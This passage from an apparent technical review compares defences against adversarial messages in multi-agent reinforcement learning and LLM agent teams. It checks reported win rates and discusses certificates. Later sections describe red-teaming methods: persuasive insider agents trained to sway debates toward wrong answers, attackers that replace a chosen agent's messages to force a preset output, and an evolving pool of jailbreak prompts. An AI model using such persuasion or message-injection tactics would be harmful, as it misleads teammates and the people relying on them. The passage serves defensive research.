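The standard deviation fell by 35–43%. On StarCraft, the agents achieved this without communicating more, but in Predator Prey the average rose by about 9%. DMAC therefore made communication more even, but this may not explain the team's robustness, since retraining may also have taught the agents to cope better with missing information. A comparison with a team trained under the same number of random cuts would help separate the two effects and show whether the adversary needs to choose its cuts well.

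### Win rates under attack

Ma and colleagues tested the teams on all four tasks against two attacks that change messages instead of cutting them. The first uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the team's reward. They call it white-box because it has access to this reward, though the term usually implies more access than that. The second replaces messages with random ones from the valid range. They compared DMAC with R-MACRL's message filter and with AME, in which agents combine decisions based on several random subsets of their messages.

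The table gives win rates under the learned attack, with T2MAC first and I2C second in each cell. A win means completing the task, such as reaching the landmarks without a collision.

| Defence | StarCraft | Cooperative Navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% / 22.4% | 30.1% / 24.3% | 45.8% / 37.7% | 37.9% / 32.5% |
| R-MACRL | 33.2% / 29.6% | 39.8% / 30.1% | 47.4% / 40.2% | 38.2% / 35.9% |
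| AME | 37.6% / 33.9% | 42.4% / 38.1% | 50.8% / 43.6% | 40.5% / 37.2% |
| DMAC | 60.4% / 58.3% | 62.7% / 59.9% | 70.4% / 67.3% | 66.3% / 62.5% |

Without an attack, the unprotected T2MAC team wins 81.2% of its StarCraft battles, so the attack lowers its win rate by 53.4 percentage points. DMAC recovers 61% of that loss, compared with 18% for AME and 10% for R-MACRL. On the other three tasks, DMAC recovers 54–57% of T2MAC's loss.

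Random messages gave similar results:

| Defence | StarCraft | Cooperative Navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% / 27.4% | 37.7% / 30.8% | 43.6% / 38.2% | 39.1% / 35.7% |
| R-MACRL | 36.7% / 30.5% | 42.6% / 39.4% | 49.1% / 42.7% | 40.2% / 38.2% |
| AME | 39.3% / 34.4% | 48.2% / 46.1% | 53.5% / 50.7% | 43.7% / 40.6% |
| DMAC | 69.9% / 66.4% | 70.1% / 68.2% | 73.8% / 70.1% | 74.4% / 71.9% |

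At least on Traffic Junction, the learned attacker probably fell well short of the worst case. It was meant to find the most harmful messages, but the unprotected T2MAC team did slightly worse against random messages (43.6%) than against the learned attack (45.8%).

It is also unclear whether the attacker trained against the DMAC team. Ma and colleagues call the attacker adaptive, but they also write that the DMAC team and the unprotected team faced "the same attack". If they trained the attacker only against the unprotected team, DMAC's advantage could partly come from changing the communication pattern the attacker had learned to exploit.

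R-MACRL's filter recovers only 3.5% of T2MAC's loss on Traffic Junction here, but in its original paper it recovered about 73% of the loss on the easy junction map. In that paper, the filter faced the attacker it had trained against, and one sender was compromised. The filter also leaves the agents' policies unchanged, whereas DMAC retrains the communication policy. The lower figure may reflect the filter's use outside its original setting more than how well it can work.

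Neither table includes a team that doesn't communicate, although a useful defence should score at least as well as one. Sun and colleagues tested T2MAC in StarCraft settings with a reduced sight range, to make communication important. Ma and colleagues used the map 1c3s5z, which has nine units of three types. If a team that doesn't communicate can win more than 60% of its battles on that map, it would do better than the DMAC team does under the learned attack.

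### The headline gain

Ma and colleagues summarise the benefit as a relative improvement over the baselines. For T2MAC under the learned attack, they give 47.9% as the smallest gain. Their own win rates lead to a lower figure:

| DMAC compared with | StarCraft | Cooperative Navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AME, relative gain | 60.6% | 47.9% | 38.6% | 63.7% |
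| AME, percentage points | 22.8 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 25.8 |
| R-MACRL, relative gain | 81.9% | 57.5% | 48.5% | 73.6% |
| R-MACRL, percentage points | 27.2 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 28.1 |

The minimum is 38.6%, on Traffic Junction against AME. The stated 47.9% matches the result for Cooperative Navigation, so Ma and colleagues may have overlooked the lower figure. The relative gains look large partly because the baselines score low, but DMAC still leads AME by a substantial 20 to 26 percentage points or so.

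### Why missing messages might prepare a team for false ones

DMAC's agents trained with messages cut, but both tests gave them false messages instead. In that respect, the tests were more demanding than those of ROMANCE and MA3C, whose test attackers came from the same kind of generator as their training attackers.

One plausible explanation is that cuts teach agents to rely on several senders. T2MAC's rule for combining messages shows how this could help. A message gives a belief bₖ in each action k, plus an uncertainty u, and these add up to 1. Two messages combine as follows:

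bₖ = (bₖ₁bₖ₂ + bₖ₁u₂ + bₖ₂u₁) / (1 − C) and u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

where C measures how much they disagree. Suppose an agent that sees nothing has to choose between left and right, and the correct choice is right. Honest teammates send a belief of 0.8 in "right" with an uncertainty of 0.2. An attacker alters one message to a belief of 0.8 in "left". If the agent listens only to that sender, it goes left. If it also hears from two honest teammates, the combined belief is 0.83 in "right" and 0.14 in "left", so it chooses correctly.

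This protection fails if the attacker raises the false belief to 0.99. The result is then 0.80 for "left" and 0.19 for "right", and the agent goes the wrong way despite the two honest messages. T2MAC sets no upper limit on evidence, so an attacker could do this by raising the evidence in the message from 8 units to 198. Extra senders are therefore most useful when the attacker has a limited perturbation budget and can't reach most of the channels.

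An agent can also notice when a message fails to arrive and learn a fallback, but a false message gives it no such signal. In the scout and walker example, training with cuts would teach the walker what to do without a message, but a false message would mislead it just as easily as before.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents a later method that, like DMAC, aims to disrupt how agents work together, but it attacks observations and actions. The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods.

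### Clean performance

DMAC also raised the win rate without an attack for both policies on every task. T2MAC is again first in each cell.

| Defence | StarCraft | Cooperative Navigation | Traffic Junction | Predator Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% / 76.9% | 87.4% / 80.1% | 91.7% / 85.2% | 88.6% / 82.4% |
| R-MACRL | 80.9% / 76.1% | 84.9% / 79.8% | 90.8% / 86.2% | 88.0% / 82.9% |
| AME | 82.2% / 77.1% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 91.9% / 87.3% | 89.2% / 84.2% |
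| DMAC | 83.7% / 79.4% | 89.5% / 83.6% | 93.8% / 90.4% | 90.7% / 88.1% |

The R-MACRL row shows the filter's effect on clean performance, a measurement missing from the original paper. The change ranged from −2.5 to +1.0 percentage points, and performance fell in six of the eight cases. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop on StarCraft to the filter changing correct messages.

DMAC improves T2MAC by 2.1 to 2.5 points and I2C by 2.5 to 5.7. Practice with missing messages may have stopped the agents from relying too much on particular teammates. But DMAC's teams also received additional training, which could account for some of the gain.

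None of these tables has error bars, which matters most for the small gains. If each StarCraft figure came from 1,000 battles, the difference between two win rates near 82% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance alone. T2MAC's gain of 2.5 points would then be within the normal range of error, even before counting differences between training runs. But all eight results improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. DMAC's lead of about 20 points or more under the learned attack is much harder to explain by chance, although the results of some methods compared with MA3C varied even more than that between runs on Hallway.

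## Defences that train no attacker

AME (ablated message ensemble) was the strongest defence after DMAC in Ma and colleagues' tests, although its teams never train under attack. It relies on teammates sending overlapping information, so that a receiver can follow what most of the messages imply and ignore a few false ones. Sun, Zheng and colleagues introduced the method in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), which the ICLR conference published in 2023 as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*.

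### Deciding by vote

An attacker with a large enough budget could make the scout's only channel useless. Suppose instead that three scouts see the target and the attacker controls one of them. If the walker works out a direction from each message separately and follows the majority, it goes the right way by two votes to one, however much the attacker changes the third message.

AME applies this idea to small groups of messages. In a team of N agents, each receiver gets N−1 messages.

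1. During training, the agent picks k of its messages at random at every step and acts on those alone. The policy can come from any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. After training, the agent runs the same policy on every possible subset of k messages, and each subset proposes an action.
3. If the actions are discrete, the agent takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, it takes the median of each component.

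The method needs only one trained network, so training takes no more computation than usual. Execution takes more. With ten agents and k = 2, the agent runs its policy 36 times for each decision.

### The certificate and its conditions

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds against every attack within stated limits. Sun, Zheng and colleagues let the attacker replace up to C of a receiver's messages with anything, where C < (N−1)/2. The receiver doesn't know which messages are false.

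For discrete actions, the certificate holds when the winning action's vote count, u_max, satisfies

u_max > (N−1 choose k) − (N−1−C choose k)

The right-hand side is the number of subsets that contain at least one corrupted message. If the winning action has more votes than that, at least one of those votes must have come from a clean subset. The agent's action is then "benign", meaning the policy would choose it from some subset of the original messages.

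For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be clean:

(N−1−C choose k) > ½ (N−1 choose k)

Each component of the chosen action then lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets give. If two clean subsets give speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe. But if one gives a left turn around an obstacle and the other a right turn, steering between the two may cause a collision.

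The following table applies both conditions to a receiver with eight incoming messages, two of them corrupted.

| Subset size k | All subsets | Clean | Corrupted | Votes needed (discrete) | Clean majority (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 13 | 14 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | 20 | 36 | 37 | No |

With k = 2, the continuous condition holds by a narrow margin. The discrete condition holds against any attack if at least 14 of the 15 clean subsets agree. With k = 3, there are only 20 clean subsets, so an action can reach 37 votes only if many corrupted subsets also support it, and an attacker who controls those subsets' votes can prevent that.

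A certified action may still be a poor one. Suppose that k = 2 and 14 clean subsets vote "right", while another clean subset, which lacks an important message, votes "left". The attacker can set all 13 corrupted votes to "left" and produce a tie. The certificate allows either action, because at least one clean subset voted for each.

Corruption close to the limit of "fewer than half" also restricts how many messages each vote can use. If three of the eight messages are corrupted, only 10 of the 28 pairs are clean, so the continuous guarantee requires k = 1, and the agent must base every vote on a single message.

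### From actions to rewards

Sun, Zheng and colleagues also derive guarantees for the agent's total reward. For discrete actions, if both conditions hold at every step, the agent earns at least as much under attack as the policy from step 1 would earn in its worst possible run without an attack.

That worst run may be very bad, since the random subsets could keep missing the useful messages. Sun, Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating this minimum by running the policy during training. But with 28 possible pairs at each of 200 steps, a sample of runs will very likely miss the worst one and make the estimate too optimistic.

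For continuous actions, the guarantee is

value under attack ≥ V − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here V is the value of the same policy without an attack, and V_max is the largest absolute value any policy can have. ε_R and ε_P limit how much the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state can differ between actions in the certified range.

This bound is useful only when those differences are tiny. In a deterministic simulator, two actions that lead to even slightly different positions give ε_P its maximum value of 2. If γ = 0.99, the formula then subtracts at least 198 times V_max, so the bound is lower than any reward the agent could get. The guarantee on individual actions still holds, but it no longer gives useful information about the long-term result.

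### Tests within the certified limits

Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested AME mainly on two tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. An agent loses 0.5 points for every step it still has food to find. In InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they observe. Both tests used k = 2, the largest value for which the continuous guarantee covers two corrupted messages.

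The researchers corrupted one, two or three of the messages to a single victim. Some attacks followed simple rules, such as sending random messages or swapping the demand figures of popular and unpopular products. Another used reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. With one or two corrupted messages, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, which exceeds the limit, AME still did better than the alternatives. Charts show the results, averaged over five training runs.

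These charts also show the score of an agent that doesn't communicate. Under strong learned attacks, the undefended agent and an agent that had trained against attackers sometimes scored lower than that.

That second agent had trained in alternation with learned attackers that corrupted two messages, yet it was no more robust than the undefended agent. Sun, Zheng and colleagues suspect the training failed because there were too many agents, the agents couldn't tell which channels were under attack, and the changes were too large to adapt to. This is evidence against simple adversarial training when attackers can change messages without limit. It doesn't settle how well training against a varied population of attackers would work, because the baseline didn't use one.

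A third task had nine agents classify a handwritten digit, with each agent seeing a 5 × 5 patch of a 28 × 28 image at a time. AME still did well when six of the eight incoming messages were random, far more than its certified limit. Random messages are a much weaker attack than the worst case, in which all the false messages push the agent toward the same wrong action.

For large teams, the agent can save computation by polling a random sample of subsets, but this weakens the guarantee considerably. With eight messages, two corrupted and k = 2, a single random pair is clean 54% of the time. Polling five pairs raises the chance of a clean majority to only 57%. These chances are for one decision, and an episode of FoodCollector can have 200 decisions. In practice, AME with a single pair still scored much higher under attack than an undefended agent.

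### AME in the MA3C comparison

AME looks much weaker in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. The table compares its success rates with MA3C's against the same held-out attackers.

| Task | AME, no attack | AME, random noise | AME, held-out attackers | MA3C, held-out attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway-6x6 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Hallway-4x5x9 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
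| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GP-4r | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| GP-9r | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

In these tests, the attackers change the messages on every channel. AME's vote therefore has no clean subset of messages to draw on, and its certificate can't apply. The low scores show how AME performs when its main assumption fails completely, but they don't contradict its theory.

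On Hallway-6x6, AME may amount to ordinary training. With two corridors, there are presumably two agents, and each receives one message. The only possible subset is then that message. AME's scores are also close to those of the unhardened team, which were 1.00, 0.58 and 0.09 in the same three tests.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AME is better suited to partial attacks, so they also tested it with only some channels under attack. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, AME scored 0.60 ± 0.06 and MA3C scored 0.81 ± 0.01. Without an attack, AME scored 0.21 higher and MA3C 0.05 higher.

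This test is fairer, but it still doesn't meet AME's condition that fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false. The StarCraft and Gold Panner teams each have three agents, so each agent receives two messages, and one false message is enough to break the condition. A vote with k = 1 can then end in a one-to-one tie. Of the six tasks, only 1o_10b_vs_1r, with eleven agents, gives receivers enough messages for a useful vote, and there the attack barely hurts even an unhardened team. The comparison supports MA3C for small teams but doesn't show which method is better where AME's guarantee holds.

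### When one message is vital

AME's failure on Gold Panner is more serious because it happens without any attack. AME scores 0.23 ± 0.37 on the smaller map and 0.00 on the larger one, whereas the unhardened team scores 0.88 and 0.82. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a few channels are vital to this task and that AME's random subsets may leave out their messages.

The structure of the task supports this explanation. Each agent that can't see the gold receives one message from the agent that can and one from an agent that knows no more than it does. If k = 1, the informed and uninformed messages each get one of the two votes.

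A larger team doesn't remove the problem. If only one of eight senders knows the answer and k = 2, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those 7 unless they disagree. Raising k to 3 increases the share of groups containing that message from 25% to 37.5%. But if two messages are corrupted, most groups of three contain at least one of them, so the agent loses the clean majority it needs. In tests by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, a larger k also improved performance without an attack but gave less protection against one.

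### What a certificate adds, and its cost

A defence trained against attackers may still fail against a new one, as Xue and colleagues' fixed filter did. While its conditions hold, AME's guarantee on actions doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it covers an attacker that knows the whole policy or uses a more powerful learning algorithm. The agent can check the discrete condition during execution by counting its votes, if its assumed value of C is correct.

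To use AME, designers have to know that most messages will be honest and that honest senders share enough information to agree. Each vote also ignores most of the available messages. MA3C needs neither a majority of honest channels nor several informed senders, but it assumes a limit on how far the attacker changes each message. An operator therefore has more reason to use AME when expecting a few fully compromised senders, and MA3C when expecting small errors on every link. Neither method can recover information that only one sender had if an attacker has completely replaced it.

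Removing false messages before the vote could let an agent use larger subsets of messages. In a team of 30 with three corrupted messages, the largest subset that satisfies the continuous condition has five messages, but it has eight if the agent correctly removes one of the three. To identify false messages, Sun, Zheng and colleagues propose comparing the action that each message suggests on its own with the median suggestion. In a test with two compromised senders and six honest ones, the compromised senders' suggestions were further from the median on average.

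### Judging messages by what the receiver knows

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, first published online in December 2023) presents ADMAC, a system in which an agent judges each message it receives by what it has seen itself. For example, an agent has good reason to doubt a message that places the target where the agent has already searched without success. ADMAC keeps doubtful messages but reduces their influence.

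Each message contributes a separate score for every possible action. The agent computes its total scores as

v = b(h) + Σⱼ wⱼ g(o, mⱼ)

where b(h) holds the scores from the agent's own history h, and g(o, mⱼ) holds those from message mⱼ together with the current observation o. The weight wⱼ, between 0 and 1, comes from a network called the reliability estimator. A standard function, softmax, then turns the total scores into probabilities for the actions.

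Suppose an agent's own history gives "right" a score of 0.5 and "left" a score of 0. An honest message adds 1 to "right" and a false one adds 2 to "left". If both messages have weight 1, the totals are 1.5 for "right" and 2 for "left", so the agent goes left 62% of the time. If the estimator gives the honest message a weight of 0.9 and the false one 0.2, the totals become 1.4 and 0.4, and the agent goes right 73% of the time.

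The team first learns its task without attacks. The developers then generate about 300,000 examples, some with random messages and others with messages altered using the network's gradients. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without interference. An altered message can therefore count as reliable, and an unaltered but misleading one as unreliable. Finally, the estimator learns to predict these labels.

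ADMAC therefore trains no attacking policy, but it does need examples of attacks. Like R-MACRL's filter, it learns from labels that only a simulator can provide. Unlike the filter, it doesn't try to reconstruct the original message. Yu and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical because a useful message must contain something the receiver doesn't know.

The tests of ADMAC used five agents on versions of FoodCollector and Predator Prey, and on Treasure Hunt, where each agent knows only the location of its own treasure and needs others to collect it. Messages were exposed to Gaussian noise and to three attacks that search for harmful messages, and each message had a set probability of being altered. Teams using ADMAC finished fastest overall. Adversarial training helped under strong attacks but slightly slowed the team when there was no attack. AME gave some protection, but it performed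 poorly without an attack, which worsened its overall results.

These conditions were again hard for AME. Each agent received four messages, so AME's assumption holds only if at most one is corrupted. When each message has a 0.3 probability of being attacked, two or more of the four are corrupted about 35% of the time.

Yu and colleagues stress that ADMAC had no prior information about the four test attacks. It had not seen their exact methods, but two of them follow gradients, as does one of the attacks used to train its estimator. None of the four test attacks learned over many episodes how to exploit ADMAC. An adaptive attacker might find false messages that fit the receiver's observations and so receive a high weight.

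An ablation suggests that most of the remaining weakness lies in the estimator. The team was more robust with a hypothetical estimator that always matched the labels than with the real one, and the gap was smaller where the real estimator was more accurate. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains unique information. The walker in the corridor is an extreme case, because it sees nothing that could confirm or contradict the scout.

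### Messages built to tolerate errors

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Herm, a system that changes the format of messages instead of how the receiver weighs them. Herm encodes what an agent has seen and done as long lists of numbers called hypervectors. Each concept, such as "enemy" or "position", starts with its own random vector. Random vectors with many components are nearly unrelated to one another, so moderate noise is unlikely to turn one into another. Two fixed operations combine the concept vectors into statements such as "this enemy is at this position".

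Herm encodes numerical values so that similar values have similar vectors. It picks one random vector for the lowest value and one for the highest, then encodes the values in between by replacing part of the first vector with the matching part of the second. With 128 components on a scale from 0 to 10, the vectors for 7 and 8 differ in 13 places. A small error should therefore change the meaning only slightly.

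Song and colleagues tested Herm on messages corrupted by Gaussian noise and by gradient attacks. They compared it with CroMAC, another robust communication method, and with AME added to the communication method MAIC. The table gives success rates in percent with no attack, under the strongest single-step attack and under the strongest five-step attack.

| Task | CroMAC | MAIC with AME | Herm |
|---|---|---|---|
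| StarCraft, 5m_large | 16.3 / 0.5 / 1.6 | 48.9 / 15.1 / 36.0 | 67.2 / 18.6 / 33.9 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | 64.5 / 0.8 / 24.7 | 77.8 / 6.2 / 37.5 | 79.0 / 25.1 / 58.5 |
| Hallway 4 | 99.3 / 0.0 / 17.3 | 5.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 92.7 / 97.5 |
| Hallway 5 | 98.1 / 13.5 / 44.1 | 3.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 90.2 / 100.0 |

The results are striking on Hallway but less so on 5m_large, where the single-step attack removes about 72% of Herm's success rate and 69% of the rate for MAIC with AME. Herm still scores higher under that attack, mostly because it plays better without one. Under the five-step attack, it scores slightly lower than MAIC with AME.

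Without an attack, AME failed on Hallway in the tests by Song and colleagues but scored 0.98 on Hallway-4x5x9 in those by Yuan and colleagues. The two groups used different communication methods and versions of the task, so AME's performance without an attack seems to depend heavily on the setup. Song and colleagues attribute the low scores to the importance of every message in a small team, which is similar to Yuan and colleagues' explanation for Gold Panner.

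The attacks on Herm were fairly limited. The five-step attack never did more damage than the single-step attack at the same strength setting, possibly because Song and colleagues also restricted its total size. Both attacks are designed only to change the agent's choice of action, and neither learns from the team's losses over time. The comparison also leaves out MA3C and DMAC.

An error-tolerant format protects a message's meaning but doesn't prove who sent it. An attacker who knew Herm's vectors could encode a false enemy position correctly, and the receiver would decode it and see no sign of damage. AME's vote could still reject that message if enough honest senders contradicted it.

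## Attackers trained against teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a large language model to read a task and its teammates' messages, then write a reply or take an action. Teams of these agents debate questions, write software and check each other's work. They communicate in sentences, and a false sentence can be as well formed as a true one. Few researchers have trained an attacker to target these messages and then retrained the team. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persuasion from Within* for agents that debate exam questions. Two systems from 2025, Evo-MARL and AdvEvo-MARL, train teams to resist harmful requests, only some of which are passed between agents.

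### Limits on an altered sentence

The number of words an attacker changes in a message is a poor guide to the harm. If the scout in the corridor writes "The target is on your right", changing "right" to "left" sends the walker the wrong way, but rewriting the whole sentence as "Go east for three cells" still leads it to the target. Sentences also lack a scale, like that of the scout's numerical signals, on which to set a perturbation budget.

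One substitute is to require that the altered message keep roughly its original meaning. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. One way to write such a limit is

cos( p(m), p(m̂) ) ≥ c

where p(m) is the embedding of the honest message, p(m̂) that of the altered one, and c a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This limit is only as good as the embedding. "On your right" and "on your left" share a topic and most of their words, so a model may place them close together even though they mean opposite things to the walker.

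Most studies limit the attacker's access instead. Ju and colleagues make the attacker one of the four agents in a team. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), the attacker is also a single agent and must keep to the same length limit and output format as the honest agents. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change only the messages that reach one chosen agent, which in a fully connected team of three means two of the six channels.

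These limits leave the content of a corrupted message almost free, as AME's assumption does.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) control corruption more finely by setting both the share of an agent's messages that contain errors and the share of lines in each message that are faulty. More corruption didn't always do more harm. In three of their six systems, performance on coding tasks rose when the share of faulty lines went from 40% to 60%, because the errors became obvious and teammates asked for corrections.

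A false number can only shift the receiver's scores, but a sentence can also contain an instruction, such as to drop the current task. A language model reads that instruction in the same stream of text as its real ones. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) therefore counts every message as a possible entry point for an attack, and adds that the number of message flows grows faster than the number of agents.

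### The damage from one bad agent or one exposed receiver

Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured the effect on coding, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. They either rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Average performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent reports to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams. They attribute the resilience of hierarchical teams to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer.

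The exact size of this advantage is doubtful. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. The linear and flat groups also each include a system that only writes code, the task where faulty agents did the most damage, while the hierarchical group has no such system. This could exaggerate the difference, depending on how Huang and colleagues averaged the results.

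He and colleagues used a language model as the attacker. The attacker reads the messages meant for one agent, replaces them, and revises its approach after seeing how the team responds. It learns nothing from one task to the next. In one set of tests, it tried to make the team produce an output chosen in advance. The table gives its success rates for teams built with AutoGen, a common software framework. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

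| Structure | Agents | MMLU biology | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Tree | 6 | 40.7% | 90.4% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 43.9% | 96.3% |
| Random links | 4 | 51.5% | 82.6% |

The chain was by far the easiest structure to attack on the exam, but structure mattered much less for code. He et al. suggest that teammates notice a changed exam answer, whereas a program with an unwanted addition still does its job.

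The victim's position mattered as much as the structure. In the fully connected team, targeting the last agent to speak instead of the second raised the attack's success rate on the exam from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of one of the four agents at the bottom raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. The low figures in the table are therefore partly due to the choice of victim.

More persuasive wording also helped the attacker, whose success rate on the exam in the fully connected team rose from 13.6% at the lowest of three levels of persuasiveness to 43.9% at the highest.

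Tighter rules about what each agent may produce seemed to offer some protection in tests by He and colleagues on two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, where agents work in a simple chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, which sets a goal and an expected output for each phase of work, the attack never succeeded through the two executive roles, but it succeeded 45–69% of the time through the two roles that take part in coding.

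*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that one saboteur hardly reduced a team's performance in a survival exercise, in which the team ranks items by usefulness. The saboteur received the worst possible ranking and tried to spoil the result. The proposed explanation is that discussion dilutes any extreme view, including an expert's, much as CommNet's averaging dilutes one bad message. But the saboteur was following a simple instruction and had not been trained to persuade the others.

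### Training debaters to resist a persuasive insider

The debates in the study by Ju and colleagues have three honest agents, one insider and three rounds. Each agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone, then reads the others' arguments and may change its answer. The final decision is a majority vote among the honest agents, so the insider can do harm only by persuading them to change their answers.

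Ju and colleagues trained the insider in a simulation. They taught a small language model to imitate the honest agents, using about 3,000 recorded debates, and let the insider practise against this imitation. For each question, the insider argues for a particular wrong answer. Its reward in round t is

rₜ = (final reward, in the last round only) + α [ Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ ] + (a term for well-formed text)

Here Φ is the average probability that the honest agents choose the wrong answer, and α is a weight. If Φ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in one round, the insider receives 0.2α even if the debate isn't over. The final reward is positive if the honest majority settles on the wrong answer and negative if it settles on the correct one.

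To harden the team, Ju and colleagues ran the insider against the real agents and collected the situations in which it attacked them. They sampled several replies to each situation and compared them with the answer the same agent had given in a debate without an attack. A reply with the same answer counts as "consistent", and any other reply counts as "swayed". They then retrained the agents' model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

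L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ is a consistent reply, y⁻ a swayed one, π the model in training, π₀ the original model, β a constant and σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the consistent reply becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the swayed one.

The insider used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, and the honest agents used the larger Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy on 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, averaged over three runs.

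| Defence | No attack | Under attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | – |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 48% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% | 26% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% | 16% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% | almost 100% |

The other three defences filter or restrict what an agent accepts from its teammates. W-MSR was designed for numerical values, SAC evaluates the meaning of messages, and CP-WBFT relies on the agents' confidence. Ju and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough when the harmful messages are well formed and persuasive. A separate language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13% of debates. It also wrongly flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates without an attack.

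The hardened agents were also more resistant to P-RL, a persuasion attacker from another research group. Under attack, their accuracy fell to 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for the original agents. This is better evidence of general robustness than MA3C's held-out test.

Neither attacker had trained against the hardened agents, however. Ju and colleagues used an earlier version of the insider to produce the training data and didn't retrain the final version afterwards. They list the lack of adaptive attacks as a limitation. R-MACRL's filter also worked well until Xue and colleagues let its attacker learn again. Ju and colleagues also didn't alternate between training the attacker and training the agents, so the agents have practised against only one line of attackers.

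The training labels reward consistency rather than correctness, so an agent that gave a wrong answer in the honest debate learns to keep giving it. An agent could even satisfy the labels by ignoring all arguments, just as the walker could stop listening to the scout. The agents' higher accuracy without an attack suggests they didn't go that far. But the main comparison doesn't include a score for agents that answer alone or measure how often a hardened agent still accepts a correct argument from an honest teammate.

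Ju and colleagues also tested the insider in a game where agents must agree on a position along a line. The insider cut the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%. The attack was strongest when the insider could reach every honest agent, and it failed when the insider was at the end of a chain, linked to only one of them. Ju and colleagues didn't try adversarial training in this game, so the evidence for the defence comes only from debates.

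### Evo-MARL: an evolving pool of attack prompts

*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to produce content it should refuse. The attacker is a pool of such prompts, with no policy of its own. The method randomly changes and recombines prompts to make new ones, then builds the next generation from those that succeed against the team.

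During training, three agents work in a chain. The first analyses a problem, the second solves it and the third checks the answer.

1. The algorithm picks one agent at random and inserts an attack prompt into its reply, then into the reply of every agent after it.
2. The team earns +1 if its final response is safe and another +0.5 if it is correct. Unsafe or incorrect responses bring negative rewards.
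3. The agents, which all share one set of weights, learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method samples several responses to the same query and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
4. The pool evolves according to which prompts succeeded.

The training attacks therefore enter through messages between agents. Pan and colleagues measured the results with the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The first three rows show how often an attack succeeded, so lower is better.

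| Test | 1.5B, before → after | 3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 22.6% → 17.4% | 51.7% → 46.5% |
| HarmBench | 69% → 48% | 76% → 68% |
| MultiJail | 17% → 13% | 43% → 36% |
| MATH accuracy | 43% → 48% | 57% → 60% |
| Creative writing score | 8.2% → 8.6% | 13.8% → 15.2% |

Every score improved. Attack success fell by 21 percentage points (30% in relative terms) for the 1.5B team on HarmBench, but by only 4 to 8 points in the other results. The paper claims a reduction of up to 22%, which matches neither the absolute nor the relative figure for the largest drop. The maths test had only 100 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, and the gains there may be due to chance.

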